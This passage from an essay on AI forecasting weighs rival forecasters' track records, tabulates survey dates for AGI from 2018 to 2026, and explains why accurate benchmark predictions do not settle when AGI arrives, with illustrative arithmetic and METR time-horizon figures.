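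Both camps signed the forecast about new science, so its failure counts against both, but it should count less against Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. They agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would take until 2029, so they must have thought early discoveries fairly likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they gave such discoveries a 40% chance and Narayanan and Kapoor gave them 10%. An observer who began with even odds between the two views should then give Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen's view 80%. The real shift should be smaller, though still in their favour, because Narayanan and Kapoor's diffusion view is mainly about what happens after a discovery.

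### Why an accurate score doesn't give a date

Dates for AGI have also moved among people outside the two camps, but the questions keep changing:

| Who | Milestone | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, published 2018 | Machines better at every task | 2061 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | "Advanced AI" | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
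| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

The researchers' dates come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which warns that such surveys are sensitive to wording and to who replies. The 2022 date is from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

LEAP counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The 2050 date also leaves out the possibility that the panel won't agree AGI exists before 2100, which the median expert gives a 20% chance. With that included, the probability of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from two different questions.

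These experts could be right about 2050 despite being wrong about FrontierMath. Epoch AI found that AI Digest respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the second group's slight lead could easily be due to chance. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades. He and Lifland differ mainly over how close a high score brings us to AGI.

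A forecaster's record of predicting an AI index doesn't show whether they are right about the score AGI requires. Suppose the best AI scores 160 and gains 15 points a year, and two forecasters both predicted this perfectly. If one thinks AGI needs 190 points and the other thinks it needs 310, the first expects it in two years and the second in ten.

Correcting a past mistake about the speed of progress would change their forecasts by different amounts, though. If both had expected only ten points a year, one would have predicted AGI in three years and the other in 15. Learning the true rate would bring the first date forward by one year and the second by five. The same surprise should therefore shift a long forecast by more years than a short one, unless the person with the long forecast also raises their threshold for AGI.

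LEAP's experts may not have accounted for the recent pace of progress. Asked in spring 2026 when AI would manage eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, they gave even odds that it would happen by 2030. Superforecasters gave even odds by 2028, and the public by 2037. Before the survey closed, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at just over three hours by the same 80% standard. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings, or six months at the recent rate and ten at the slower one. The trend would have to slow a lot, and soon, for AI to take until 2030 to get there.
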